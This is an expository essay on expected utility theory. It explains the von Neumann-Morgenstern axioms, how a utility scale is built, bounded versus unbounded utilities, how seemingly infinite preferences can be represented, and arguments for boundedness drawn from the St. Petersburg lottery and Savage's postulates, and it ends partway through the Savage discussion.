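# Representing an agent's preferences by a bounded utility function: what it guarantees and what it cannot express

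## From preferences to a utility scale

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome so that an agent choosing between gambles prefers the one with the higher probability-weighted average of these numbers. This average is the gamble's expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea its modern form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They showed that anyone whose preferences over gambles are orderly in a few specific ways chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. A utility function is bounded if all its values lie between two fixed finite numbers, such as 0 and 1.

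Philosophers and economists disagree about whether utilities have to be bounded. The answer affects how a rational agent should treat tiny chances of enormous prizes and preferences that seem infinitely strong. It also matters to preference utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that best satisfies all individuals' preferences, added together, and so need numbers they can add. Giving everyone a utility scale from 0 to 1 may be an easy way to get such numbers, depending on where the utilities come from.

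### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An outcome is a complete way the world could turn out, as far as the agent cares about it. "I have a bathing suit" is too thin to count, because the suit is worth more on a trip to the beach than on a trip to the tennis courts. "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" comes closer. (The example is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*.)

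A lottery is an assignment of probabilities to outcomes. With three possible outcomes, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) is the lottery with a 20% chance of the first, 50% of the second and 30% of the third. A sure outcome is a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1. Lotteries can also be combined into a new lottery. In an example from Li (2025), *From Axioms to Algorithms*, playing (0.7, 0.3, 0) with probability 0.6 and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with probability 0.4 gives overall chances of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The theory treats a two-stage gamble as identical to the one-stage lottery with the same overall chances. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, concedes that some people might find the two-stage version more exciting. To account for that, a theorist has to include the excitement in the description of the outcomes.

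An agent prefers A to B when it takes A to be more desirable, or more worth choosing, than B. Many economists infer preferences directly from choices, while most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. This disagreement matters little for the construction below, except for the first axiom.

### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has four conditions, which authors word in slightly different ways.

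- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. Offered a car or a boat, she has a favourite or doesn't mind which.
- Transitivity: if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C. Someone who prefers a car to a boat and a boat to a bicycle prefers the car to the bicycle.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two she prefers. If she prefers the car to the boat, she prefers "heads the car, tails the bicycle" to "heads the boat, tails the bicycle".
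- Continuity, also called the Archimedean axiom: if A is better than B and B better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. There is some chance of the car, with the bicycle as the consolation prize, that she would swap evenly for the boat.

Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. It is not obvious that a reasonable person must prefer one or be indifferent between them. She has a preference as soon as she picks if preferences are just choices, but she may have none if they are judgements, and many philosophers think rationality does not require her to form one. A common weaker requirement, due to Richard Jeffrey, is that she should be able to fill the gaps in her preferences without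 violating the other axioms.

The standard defence of transitivity is the money pump, and Gustafsson (2022) argues that money pumps can support every axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose an agent prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. She starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays a small sum to get A back. She ends up with A again but has less money, even though she considered each trade an improvement.

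The usual argument for independence treats the mixture as a coin toss that happens after the agent chooses. If the coin lands tails, she gets the same lottery whichever option she chose. Her choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and she already has a preference between the lotteries she could get in that case. People do not always satisfy independence, and the best-known example is the pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

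The continuity axiom rules out infinitely strong preferences. In Fishburn's example, option A pays $1 for certain, and option B pays $2 unless a fair penny lands heads on all n flips, in which case the agent dies. An agent who would choose A for every n violates continuity. At 100 flips the chance of death is less than 1 in 10³⁰, and Fishburn suspects that many people would choose B for some large enough n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that people who say they would never risk death for $10 will cross the road to pick up a $10 bill.

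### Building the scale

A ranking of outcomes does not determine how to rank lotteries over them. Suppose one lottery gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first lottery. But if the numbers represent only the order of the outcomes, we could replace the 5 with 10, which raises the second lottery's average to 5 and reverses the ranking. Ranking lotteries by their averages therefore requires numbers that also represent how far apart the outcomes are.

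Frank Ramsey in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern after him, got that information by measuring outcomes against gambles. The procedure is as follows.

1. Take the agent's worst outcome and give it utility 0. Take her best outcome and give it utility 1.
2. For any other outcome X, offer her a choice between X for sure and a lottery with chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst.
3. Vary p. When p is 1 she is at least as keen on the lottery as on X, and when p is 0 she is at least as keen on X. Find the p at which she is indifferent.
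4. That p is the utility of X.

Continuity guarantees that such a p exists. Independence guarantees that there is only one, because it implies that a larger chance of the best outcome is always better. For example, suppose one lottery gives a 60% chance of the best outcome and another gives a 30% chance, and both otherwise give the worst outcome. The 30% lottery is a half-and-half mixture of the 60% lottery and the worst outcome. Since the 60% lottery is better than the worst outcome, independence implies that it is also better than this mixture.

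The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with a traveller who ranks three holidays: Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, so Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale. If she were also indifferent between a fourth destination, Dublin, and a lottery with a 2/5 chance of Cardiff and a 3/5 chance of Amsterdam, Dublin would be two fifths of the way up.

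| Destination | Matching chance of Cardiff, which is the utility u | Rescaled utility, 4u + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 |
| Dublin | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 4 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 5 |

These few answers determine her preferences between options she has never compared. Suppose she must choose between Bangkok for sure and a coin toss between Cardiff and Dublin. She finds Dublin exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.4 chance of Cardiff and a 0.6 chance of Amsterdam, so by independence she can replace Dublin with that gamble in the coin toss. The coin toss then becomes a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, with a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 chance of Cardiff. She prefers Bangkok, because she finds it as good as a 0.75 chance of Cardiff and a 0.25 chance of Amsterdam.

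The 0.7 is also the expected utility of the coin toss, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4. On the 0-to-1 scale, a lottery's expected utility is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between the lottery and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and otherwise the worst. The averaging in "expected utility" therefore needs no separate argument about long-run results from repeated gambles.

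### The theorem, and how much of the scale is arbitrary

Given a function u from outcomes to real numbers, the expected utility of a lottery L, written EU(L), is the sum over all outcomes x of the probability of x times u(x). The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a u such that, for all lotteries L and M, she finds L at least as good as M exactly when EU(L) is at least EU(M). Textbooks often state the theorem for a finite set of outcomes. Fishburn proves it for a set of any size, provided that each lottery gives positive probability to only finitely many outcomes.

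Small differences in the wording of the axioms can matter. Under Fishburn's continuity axiom, when A is strictly better than B and B is strictly better than C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and another is worse. The existence of a mixture exactly as good as B then follows from the other axioms. Li, who wrote out a proof of the theorem for the proof-checking software Lean, states continuity so that it also applies when B ties with A. This is too strong, because if B is A itself, some gamble between A and something worse would have to be better than getting A for certain, which independence forbids. No agent with any strict preference could satisfy Li's continuity and independence conditions together, so the machine-checked proof adds little to Fishburn's.

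The second half of the theorem is about uniqueness. If u represents the agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. The zero point and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are for everyday temperature scales. In the table, the middle and right-hand columns describe the same traveller, so any comparison that comes out differently in the two is an artefact of the scale. Bangkok's utility is 0.75 in the middle column and 4 in the right-hand one, so a single utility means nothing by itself. The ratio of two utilities is also meaningless, since Bangkok's is 1.88 times Dublin's in the middle column and 1.54 times in the right-hand one. Ratios of differences are the same in both columns. The difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three quarters of the difference between Amsterdam and Cardiff in each, because that fraction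 depends only on which gambles she would accept.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares utility with hardness and length. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness puts talc at 1 and topaz at 8, but only the order of the numbers is meaningful. With length, ratios are meaningful too, so one plank can be twice as long as another. A utility scale gives more information than the Mohs scale but less than a scale of length.

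### What the numbers record

The classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, and that older meaning still often misleads people. Here, utility represents preference. If someone would rather die than let his child die, the outcome in which he dies and the child lives has the higher utility for him, even though he will not enjoy it. The post *VNM expected utility theory* concludes that, in this sense of the word, an altruist cannot sacrifice his own utility for others. He can give up comfort, money or life, but if he prefers the result, it has the higher utility for him.

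Utility also need not be proportional to money. Fishburn describes the owner of a construction firm who is deciding what to bid for a job. The owner is indifferent between a sure profit of $10,000 and an even chance of either losing $10,000 or making $100,000. He is also indifferent between a sure $50,000 and an 80% chance of making $100,000, with a $10,000 loss otherwise. If the loss has utility 0 and the $100,000 profit has utility 1, then a $10,000 profit has utility 0.5 and a $50,000 profit has utility 0.8. Going from the loss to a $10,000 profit therefore adds 0.5, while going from $50,000 to $100,000 adds only 0.2. These utilities already reflect his caution about risk, so subtracting more for riskiness would count it twice. Because times are hard, he would rather take the job at a loss of up to $10,000 than go without it, so not getting the job also has utility 0. The expected utility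 of a bid is then the utility of the profit it would bring times his chance of winning with it. To maximize this, he should bid about $206,000 for work that will cost him $200,000.

The step from the loss to $10,000 and the step from $10,000 to $100,000 are each worth 0.5. They matter equally to the owner in the sense that, starting from $10,000, he would accept an even chance of rising to $100,000 or falling to the loss. We cannot tell from his choices between gambles whether the two steps would also feel equally large to him.

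Philosophers also disagree about what it means for a utility function to represent someone. One view takes utilities as basic and uses them to tell the agent what to prefer. The other, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern construction follows, takes her preferences as basic and derives the utilities from them. Several philosophers, including Lyle Zynda, have objected that an agent whom a utility function can represent need not really have one, since other, stranger representations fit the same preferences. Most of what follows needs only the modest reading, that the function is a compact description of her preferences. Her function has no built-in link to anyone else's, so nothing so far allows us to compare two people's utilities.

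### Bounded, unbounded and infinite

The construction above relied on a best and a worst outcome, but an agent may have neither. She might, for example, always prefer a longer life to a shorter one. The scale still works, because any two outcomes that she does not rank equally can serve as the reference points. Let W be the worse one, with utility 0, and G the better one, with utility 1. For an outcome X that she prefers to G, let p be the probability at which she is indifferent between getting G for certain and a gamble that gives X with probability p and W otherwise. The utility of G is 1 and the expected utility of the gamble is p × u(X), so u(X) = 1/p. If p is 1/10, X has utility 10.

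Whether her utility function is bounded above depends on how this break-even probability changes as outcomes improve. If it never drops below some fixed level, say one in fifty, no outcome has a utility above 50, and her utility function is bounded above. If it falls towards zero but stays positive for each outcome, her utility function is unbounded, though every outcome still has a finite utility. An agent who would give up G for any chance of X, however small, has no break-even probability for X. Her preferences violate continuity, so the theorem does not apply to her, and no finite utility is high enough for X. The same reasoning applies in the other direction to outcomes worse than W.

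People often confuse these cases, especially unbounded and infinite utility. If an agent's utility equals the number of years she lives, her utility function is unbounded, but every life of finite length has finite value to her. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) make a related correction about the St. Petersburg lottery, whose prizes are all finite but grow so fast that its expected value exceeds every finite number. They think people with the kind of preferences behind the St. Petersburg paradox face a problem, but say that infinite utilities are not its source.

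An agent with a bounded utility function can still always prefer more of a good. If n years of life have utility n/(n + 1), each additional year raises utility, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, but utility never reaches 1, so the agent has no best outcome.

The four axioms do not imply that utilities are bounded. The agent whose utility is the number of years satisfies all of them, because any lottery with finitely many outcomes has a finite expected value on her scale, and ranking lotteries by expected value always satisfies the axioms. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes*, another online post, makes the same observation. Utilities must be bounded if there is a best outcome and a worst one, which is always true when there are finitely many outcomes and can be true when there are infinitely many. Showing that every rational agent must have bounded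 utilities takes a further premise, usually one about lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes.

### Rescaling and squashing

The range from 0 to 1 is a convention, since we can choose the unit and zero point of a utility scale. A bounded utility function that runs from −50 to 1,000 can describe the same agent as one that runs from 0 to 1. But we can't choose whether the function is bounded, because multiplying an unbounded function by a positive constant and adding another constant never makes it bounded.

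Dividing every utility by the same positive number preserves an agent's preferences between gambles, but a nonlinear rescaling can reverse them. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 10 and 30. A gamble with even chances of 30 and 0 has expected utility 15, so the agent prefers it to a sure 10. Dividing by 30 gives utilities of 0, 1/3 and 1. The gamble is now worth 1/2 and the sure outcome 1/3, so the agent still prefers the gamble. Suppose we instead replace each utility u with u/(u + 10), which maps every utility of 0 or more into the range from 0 to 1. The three utilities become 0, 0.5 and 0.75. The gamble is then worth 0.375 and the sure outcome 0.5, so the agent would prefer the sure outcome.

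Squashing the numbers doesn't change the order of the sure outcomes, but the new numbers describe a more cautious agent. Originally, she would give up the sure 10 for any chance of the 30 greater than one in three. After squashing, she needs a chance greater than two in three.

Applying the formula to the expected utilities of whole lotteries, rather than to the utilities of outcomes, squashes the scale without changing any preference. The gamble's 15 becomes 15/25 = 0.6, which still beats 0.5. But 0.6 is not the average of 0 and 0.75, so these numbers no longer work as expected utilities. Fishburn notes that every order-preserving transformation that is not linear breaks the averaging rule in this way, unless the agent is indifferent between everything.

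The gap widens as the prize grows. On the original scale, she will give up the sure 10 for any chance better than one in a hundred of a prize with utility 1,000, or better than one in 100,000 of a prize with utility 1,000,000. On the squashed scale, the sure 10 has a utility of 0.5 and every prize has a utility below 1, so she will not trade the sure 10 for an even chance of any prize.

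## Why a preference that looks infinite becomes a finite comparison

Some people report preferences that seem too strong for any finite number to represent. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, considers someone who would not accept even one second of torture in return for eternal bliss. Taken at face value, this would make torture infinitely worse than happiness for him, which makes it awkward to add his preferences to other people's. Tomasik would rather treat the aversion as "extremely strong and finite", partly because the person may be mistaken. He may not know how bad the torture would be, and he probably gives too little weight to bliss in the distant future.

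Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leads to a finite number by another route, which works even if the person has made no mistake.

### The refusal is only a ranking

Three outcomes matter here: eternal bliss, ordinary life, and one second of torture followed by eternal bliss ("torture-then-bliss"). Presumably the person prefers bliss to ordinary life. He refuses to trade ordinary life for torture-then-bliss, so he prefers ordinary life to torture-then-bliss. These preferences only rank the three outcomes. Utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 fit the ranking, and so do 1, 0.999999 and 0.

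The torture has to be infinitely bad only if we also assume that the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose ordinary life is worth 0, each second of bliss adds 1, and the torture subtracts some amount D. Torture followed by n seconds of bliss is then worth n − D. If he prefers ordinary life however large n is, D must exceed every finite number.

The theorem doesn't need this assumption, because it assigns utilities to complete outcomes and not to seconds. The axioms allow a thousand seconds of bliss to be worth much less than a thousand times one second. Economists often give preferences over time more structure, for example by discounting the future at a constant rate, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such structure goes beyond the axioms. Even a sum over endless time can be finite. If the first year of bliss is worth 1 and each later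 year is worth 99% as much as the year before, an endless run of years is worth 100, and a torture worth −101 would outweigh all of it.

The person might insist that no length of bliss would make up for the torture. He then has infinitely many preferences, since he prefers ordinary life to torture followed by n years of bliss for every n. Finite utilities can represent all these preferences too. For example, we can give ordinary life a utility of 0.95 and torture followed by n years of bliss a utility of 0.9 × n/(n + 1). Each extra year makes the outcome better, but its utility stays below 0.9, so it never becomes as good as ordinary life.

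So a finite aversion to torture doesn't imply that enough bliss would compensate for it. The axioms guarantee only that a small enough chance of torture is worth taking for something better than ordinary life. Tomasik supposes that vast amounts of pleasure would outweigh the torture, which the theorem doesn't establish.

### Measuring the refusal with probabilities

We can measure the strength of this preference as we measured the traveller's liking for Bangkok, by comparing ordinary life for certain with a lottery. The lottery always gives eternal bliss, but with probability p a second of torture comes first. Continuity implies that the agent is indifferent between the two options at some p strictly between 0 and 1.

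Let B, O and T be the utilities of bliss, ordinary life and torture-then-bliss. At the point of indifference,

O = (1 − p)B + pT.

Writing the left side as (1 − p)O + pO and rearranging gives

p(O − T) = (1 − p)(B − O),

and therefore

(O − T)/(B − O) = (1 − p)/p.

The left side is the loss from moving from ordinary life to torture-then-bliss, divided by the gain from moving from ordinary life to bliss. If he is indifferent when p is one in a million, the ratio is 999,999. On a scale where torture-then-bliss is 0 and bliss is 1, ordinary life then has a utility of 1 − p, or 0.999999.

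| Chance of torture at which he is indifferent | Loss divided by gain | Utility of ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 0.999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 0.999999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 | 999,999,999,999 | 0.999999999999 |

The ratio grows as p shrinks, but it is finite for every p above 0. An infinite ratio would require him to refuse the lottery at every positive p and accept it only when p is 0, which continuity rules out.

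How close ordinary life's utility of 0.999999 is to that of bliss depends on which outcomes we put at the ends of the scale. Suppose we add endless torture as the new worst outcome, and the agent is indifferent between a second of torture followed by bliss for certain and a lottery that gives bliss but carries a one-in-a-million chance of endless torture. If endless torture is now 0 and bliss is still 1, torture-then-bliss moves from 0 to 0.999999, and ordinary life moves to 0.999999999999. The agent dreads the second of torture as much as before, and the loss in going from ordinary life to torture-then-bliss is still 999,999 times the gain in going from ordinary life to bliss.

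Continuity applies to prizes as small as the extra dollar in Fishburn's example, as well as to enormous ones like eternal bliss. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the prize is a second candy bar, and an agent who won't accept any chance of sudden death to get it violates continuity, even if he would risk death for something grander. Continuity likewise requires the torture-refuser to accept some chance of torture for a candy bar, though that chance could be as small as one in 10²⁰. Someone who would take such a gamble for eternal bliss may well refuse one for a candy bar.

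### From headaches to torture

Approaching torture in small steps can make the candy-bar gamble more acceptable. Suppose a series of harms runs from a mild headache to a second of torture, each only a little worse than the one before. Suppose also that the drop from an ordinary day to a headache matters 50 times as much as a candy bar, the drop from the headache to the next harm matters 50 times as much again, and so on. After ten steps, the total drop matters about 10¹⁷ times as much as the candy bar. This number is huge but finite, as it would be for any finite series of finite ratios. Someone who thinks that no chance of torture is worth a candy bar must therefore find an infinite jump between two harms in the series that barely differ.

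The philosopher Larry Temkin sees a similar conflict but draws a different lesson. According to *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2005), he finds it highly intuitive that continuity holds when the possible loss is small, and just as intuitive that no chance of a small improvement can compensate for even a tiny risk of a huge loss. To show that these clash, he also assumes transitivity and a substitution principle, which lets us replace one possible result of a lottery with an equally good one. His discussion suggests that we should give up transitivity.

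Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think his argument is flawed, but they give a better proof of the conflict. They suggest that the weak point may be continuity for small losses, because it leads to a version of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. If they are right, the refuser can resist the series of harms without giving up transitivity, but he still has to explain where the ratios stop being finite.

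### Endless bliss as one outcome

In the calculation above, eternal bliss had a utility of 1. An endless good is one outcome and gets a single number, just as a candy bar does. Its infinite duration is part of the description of the outcome, and its utility represents only which gambles the person would accept to get it.

Suppose someone thinks that every year of bliss matters equally, so we give n years of bliss a utility of n, and he prefers eternal bliss to any finite number of years. If we give eternal bliss a utility of 5,000, then 5,001 years would have a higher utility, which contradicts his preference. Any other finite utility fails in the same way.

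The problem also appears when he chooses between gambles. He might have to choose between one year of bliss for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of eternal bliss, with nothing otherwise. A one-in-a-million chance of two million years has an expected utility of 2, so he prefers it to the sure year. Eternal bliss is better still, so he must also prefer a one-in-a-million chance of that. The same argument works for any chance above 0, so he violates continuity by giving up the sure year for any chance of eternal bliss, however small.

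An agent who prefers eternal bliss to every finite length of it can satisfy continuity only if the utilities of all the finite lengths stay below some fixed number. The agent could value n years at n/(n + 1) and eternity at 1. Each additional year would then count for less in the agent's gambles than the one before. An agent who insists that the millionth year matters as much as the first has to give up either the preference for eternity or continuity. Defenders of infinite value, including those who accept Pascal's Wager, give up continuity.

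### Finite ratios without a limit

Continuity makes each ratio of loss to gain finite, but it doesn't set a common limit for them. Consider tortures lasting one, two, three seconds and so on, each followed by eternal bliss. Suppose the person is indifferent between ordinary life and the lottery when the chance of torture is one in a million for the first, one in two million for the second, one in three million for the third, and so on. The ratios are then 999,999, 1,999,999 and 2,999,999, and they keep rising by a million with each extra second.

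If ordinary life is 0 and bliss is 1, the tortures have utilities of −999,999, −1,999,999, −2,999,999 and so on. His preferences satisfy continuity, but his utilities have no lower bound, so they can't be rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

### Someone who refuses at every probability

The derivation assumes that there is some chance of torture, p, at which the person is indifferent. He may reply that there isn't one, and that he would refuse the lottery at any p above 0. His preferences then violate continuity, so the theorem doesn't apply to him and doesn't show that he is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the mathematical result from the claim that rational preferences must satisfy the axioms, and describes this claim as controversial for any choice of axioms.

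The computer scientist Daniel Lehmann defends a preference of this kind in *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*. In his example, a patient will die within weeks unless he has an operation, which will either give him a long and happy life or kill him immediately. He might choose it at any chance of success above 0, because the difference between dying now and dying in a few weeks seems insignificant next to a long life. Lehmann doesn't object to a patient who would refuse the operation if the odds were bad enough, but he thinks that one who would always accept it "cannot be considered irrational outright".

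The example is persuasive when the chance of success is one in a thousand. At one in 10³⁰, the patient would be giving up his last weeks with his family for almost no chance of success, and it's much less clear that he would still want the operation if he understood how small that chance was.

Gustafsson uses a case he calls the Lexi-Pessimist Pump to try to show that violating continuity is irrational. The case applies to the torture-refuser as follows.

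1. He holds a ticket for eternal bliss with a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of a second of torture first. Since he refuses at every probability, he considers this ticket worse than ordinary life.
2. A seller offers to swap it for a ticket to bliss with no chance of torture, in return for a payment.
3. He prefers bliss minus the payment to ordinary life, provided that the payment is not too large. He therefore also prefers it to the ticket he holds, and he pays.
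4. The seller can make the original risk as small as she likes, and he will still pay the same amount to remove it.

He would in fact pay almost anything, as long as bliss minus the payment remained slightly better than ordinary life.

This is not quite a money pump, though it looks foolish, because the torture-refuser's payment removes the small risk. Gustafsson calls it "almost a money-pump argument". He also notes that some agents who violate continuity can never be led into a sure loss. One example is an agent who satisfies the other three axioms and compares lotteries by their chance of the worst outcome, looking at the next-worst outcome only to break ties.

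Gustafsson also concedes that infinite differences in preference might justify behaviour that otherwise looks fanatical. He finds the argument compelling for agents who have no rationally permitted infinite preferences, so it has little force against the refuser, who thinks his infinite preference is permitted.

His answer may also depend on when we ask him. Tomasik thinks most people would accept a second of torture for eternal bliss but might change their minds during the torture if it were bad enough. A utility function describes a person's preferences at a particular time. If that person would accept a one-in-a-million risk today but no risk while being tortured, the theorem gives a finite ratio for today's preferences but doesn't determine which of the two attitudes should count.

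### Risks people take every day

The usual reply to someone who claims an infinite preference is to point to how he lives, such as by crossing the road for a $10 bill. Going out for coffee slightly changes a person's chance of a terrible injury, and so does staying at home. If torture were infinitely worse for him than any everyday loss, he would have to choose the job, holidays and route to the shops with the lowest chance of ending in torture, and everything else he cared about could only break ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem for an absolute moral ban on killing innocent people, since very many acts have some small chance of killing someone.

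Everyday choices can set an upper limit on the strength of the aversion. If someone knowingly accepts a risk r of a terrible outcome in return for a prize, the risk at which he would be indifferent is at least r. The loss is then at most (1 − r)/r times as large as the gain. Suppose the chance of being killed while fetching the $10 bill is one in 100 million. If he weighs this risk and still goes, losing his life matters to him at most 99,999,999 times as much as gaining $10.

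But he may not have weighed the risk of death. As Smith (2022) observes in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, people often ignore small risks in their daily decisions. If he treats a one-in-100-million chance of death as zero, only the $10 affects his decision, so he could think death infinitely worse than losing any sum of money and still cross the road.

We can't tell these two people apart from a single road crossing, but we could by changing the prize. A person who weighs the risk will accept a higher chance of death for $10,000 than for $10. A person who has an infinite aversion to death but ignores any chance below one in 10 million will stop at that limit for both prizes.

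A finite utility function can't describe the second person either, because he is indifferent between a one-in-20-million chance of death and a one-in-a-billion chance. Independence requires him to prefer the smaller chance. Smith wants to allow that some risks are small enough to ignore legitimately, and acknowledges that earlier attempts to fit such risks into decision theory ran into well-known difficulties. But the objection to the argument from everyday life doesn't depend on whether ignoring small risks is rational. If people do ignore them, their habits are only weak evidence that their preferences are finite.

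A better test states the risk explicitly and makes avoiding it require a large sacrifice. A commenter on the online post *infinite dust specks are worse than one torture* asks whether the reader would prefer ten years of annoying pain to a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a tenth of a second of excruciating pain. Someone who takes the chance can't say that he overlooked it. He might think the risk is worth taking to avoid ten years of pain, which means his aversion to the excruciating pain is finite. Or he might think that a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance should count as zero, but that is a view about probabilities and doesn't show how bad he thinks the pain is.

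## The case that utilities must be bounded

Some philosophers and economists think that rationality requires bounded utilities, even though the four axioms do not. Their arguments rely on lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes.

### The St. Petersburg lottery

In the St. Petersburg lottery, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if heads comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance of stopping at toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is $2ⁿ, so each possible stopping point adds $1 to the expected payout. There are infinitely many stopping points, so the expected payout is infinite. Yet the player has only a 1 in 64 chance of winning more than $100, and most people would pay no more than a few dollars for a ticket.

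Nicolas Bernoulli described lotteries of this kind in a letter of 1713. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli suggested that people care about money only for its usefulness, which he measured by the logarithm of wealth. Each doubling of wealth then adds the same amount of utility, so utility grows too slowly to make up for the falling probabilities. For someone who owns nothing else, the ticket is worth the same as a sure $4.

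The mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that Bernoulli's solution works only for these particular prizes. Suppose a first heads on toss n multiplies the player's wealth by e to the power 2ⁿ. This raises the logarithm of her wealth by 2ⁿ, so each possible stopping point adds 1 to her expected gain in utility, and the total is infinite again. A player who starts with $10,000 would have about $74,000 if the first heads came on the first toss, $546,000 if it came on the second and $30 million if it came on the third.

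The same construction works for any utility function without an upper limit. For each n, some outcome has a utility of at least 2ⁿ, and a lottery that gives each of these outcomes with its corresponding probability 1/2ⁿ has infinite expected utility. But if no outcome has a utility above 50, no lottery can have an expected utility above 50. Menger concluded that only bounded utility functions avoid the paradox. The economist Paul Samuelson called Menger's paper "a modern classic that stands above all criticism".

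Peters (2011) still finds two mistakes in Menger's claim that no normal person would risk a fortune on the modified game. One concerns the worst possible result, heads on the first toss, which pays about 6.4 times what the player owns. A player who stakes everything she has is therefore certain to make a large profit and has no reason to refuse.

Menger's other mistake was to calculate the expected gain from a free ticket, leaving out the price. The logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a price that could leave the player with nothing introduces an infinite loss as well as the infinite gain. Peters calculates that a player with logarithmic utility should refuse any price of about 7.4 times her wealth or more. Kenneth Arrow's summary of Menger, in which she would pay any finite sum, is therefore wrong. Peters had already rejected Menger's conclusion in *The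 time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010). He has his own reason for defending the logarithm, since its average gives the long-run growth rate of a gambler's wealth.

Peters is right about ticket prices, but the case for bounded utilities does not depend on them. A player with logarithmic utility would choose a free ticket to Menger's game over any sure sum of money, including any prize the ticket could pay. The point about the price also depends on the logarithm having no lower limit. If her utility were the square root of her wealth, owning nothing would have a utility of 0, and she would give up everything she owns for a lottery that pays $4ⁿ when the first heads comes on toss n.

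Menger's appeal to what normal people would do is weaker. Russell and Isaacs find it counterintuitive to pay a lot for a tiny chance of a huge prize, but they distrust that intuition. In one experiment, people offered no more to save 20,000 birds than others offered to save 2,000, which suggests that we are bad at judging large numbers.

Introspection has a similar weakness. The online post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* defends bounded utilities partly on the grounds that, when its author imagines better and better worlds, each improvement seems to matter less than the one before. That is a reason to think the author's own utilities are bounded. But someone else might want as many paper clips as possible and care about each one equally. To show that this person is irrational, we need to find an inconsistency in their preferences.

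### A ticket with no fair price

Russell and Isaacs imagine a woman called Lin who values every extra dollar equally, however many she has, and ask what a St. Petersburg ticket would be worth to her. A shortened version of the lottery, which pays nothing if heads has not come up within n tosses, has an expected payout of $n. The full ticket never pays less than the shortened one and sometimes pays more, so Lin prefers it to a sure $n, whatever n is.

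Lin prefers the ticket to any finite sum of money, yet the ticket is certain to pay only a finite sum. If she prefers true love to every finite sum, she does better by keeping it than by swapping it for the ticket. So nothing that she could have for certain is exactly as good as the ticket.

This conflicts with continuity, if we extend that axiom to lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. Any chance of a ticket, however small, has an infinite expected payout, so Lin would give up a sure $1 for it. There is therefore no probability at which a chance of a ticket is exactly as good as the dollar. Her expected utilities also fail to distinguish a ticket from a coin toss for a ticket, because both are infinite, although she would surely rather have the ticket. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* concludes more generally that an agent who ranks both finite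 and infinite lotteries by expected utility must have a bounded utility function.

The philosopher James Joyce gives an argument of this kind. Russell and Isaacs object that it assumes continuity, which they think decision theorists adopt only because it makes the mathematics easier. The person who refuses every chance of torture rejects continuity, so he can accept that the argument is valid and still keep his preferences. A more persuasive argument would start from principles he accepts.

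### Savage's seventh postulate

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage used seven postulates to derive both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences between acts, where an act leads to some outcome in each possible state of the world. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that the first six postulates are enough to give the agent a utility function for acts with finitely many possible outcomes. The seventh extends the theory to all other acts.

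Under the seventh postulate, an agent who finds one act at least as good as every possible outcome of a second act must find the first act at least as good as the second. The same holds with "at least as bad" throughout. For example, someone who likes her own flat at least as much as every flat in a raffle should not want to swap it for a raffle ticket. *On rereading Savage* classes the postulate as a strong form of dominance, because it compares a whole act with each outcome of another, while ordinary dominance compares two acts outcome by outcome.

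The first edition of Savage's book left open whether his postulates allowed unbounded utilities. Fishburn proved in 1970 that they do not, and later statements of Savage's theorem, such as the one in *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017), include boundedness in the conclusion. We can see why the postulates conflict with unbounded utilities by comparing Lin's ticket with a sweetened ticket, which pays $4 instead of $2 if the first toss lands heads and is otherwise the same.

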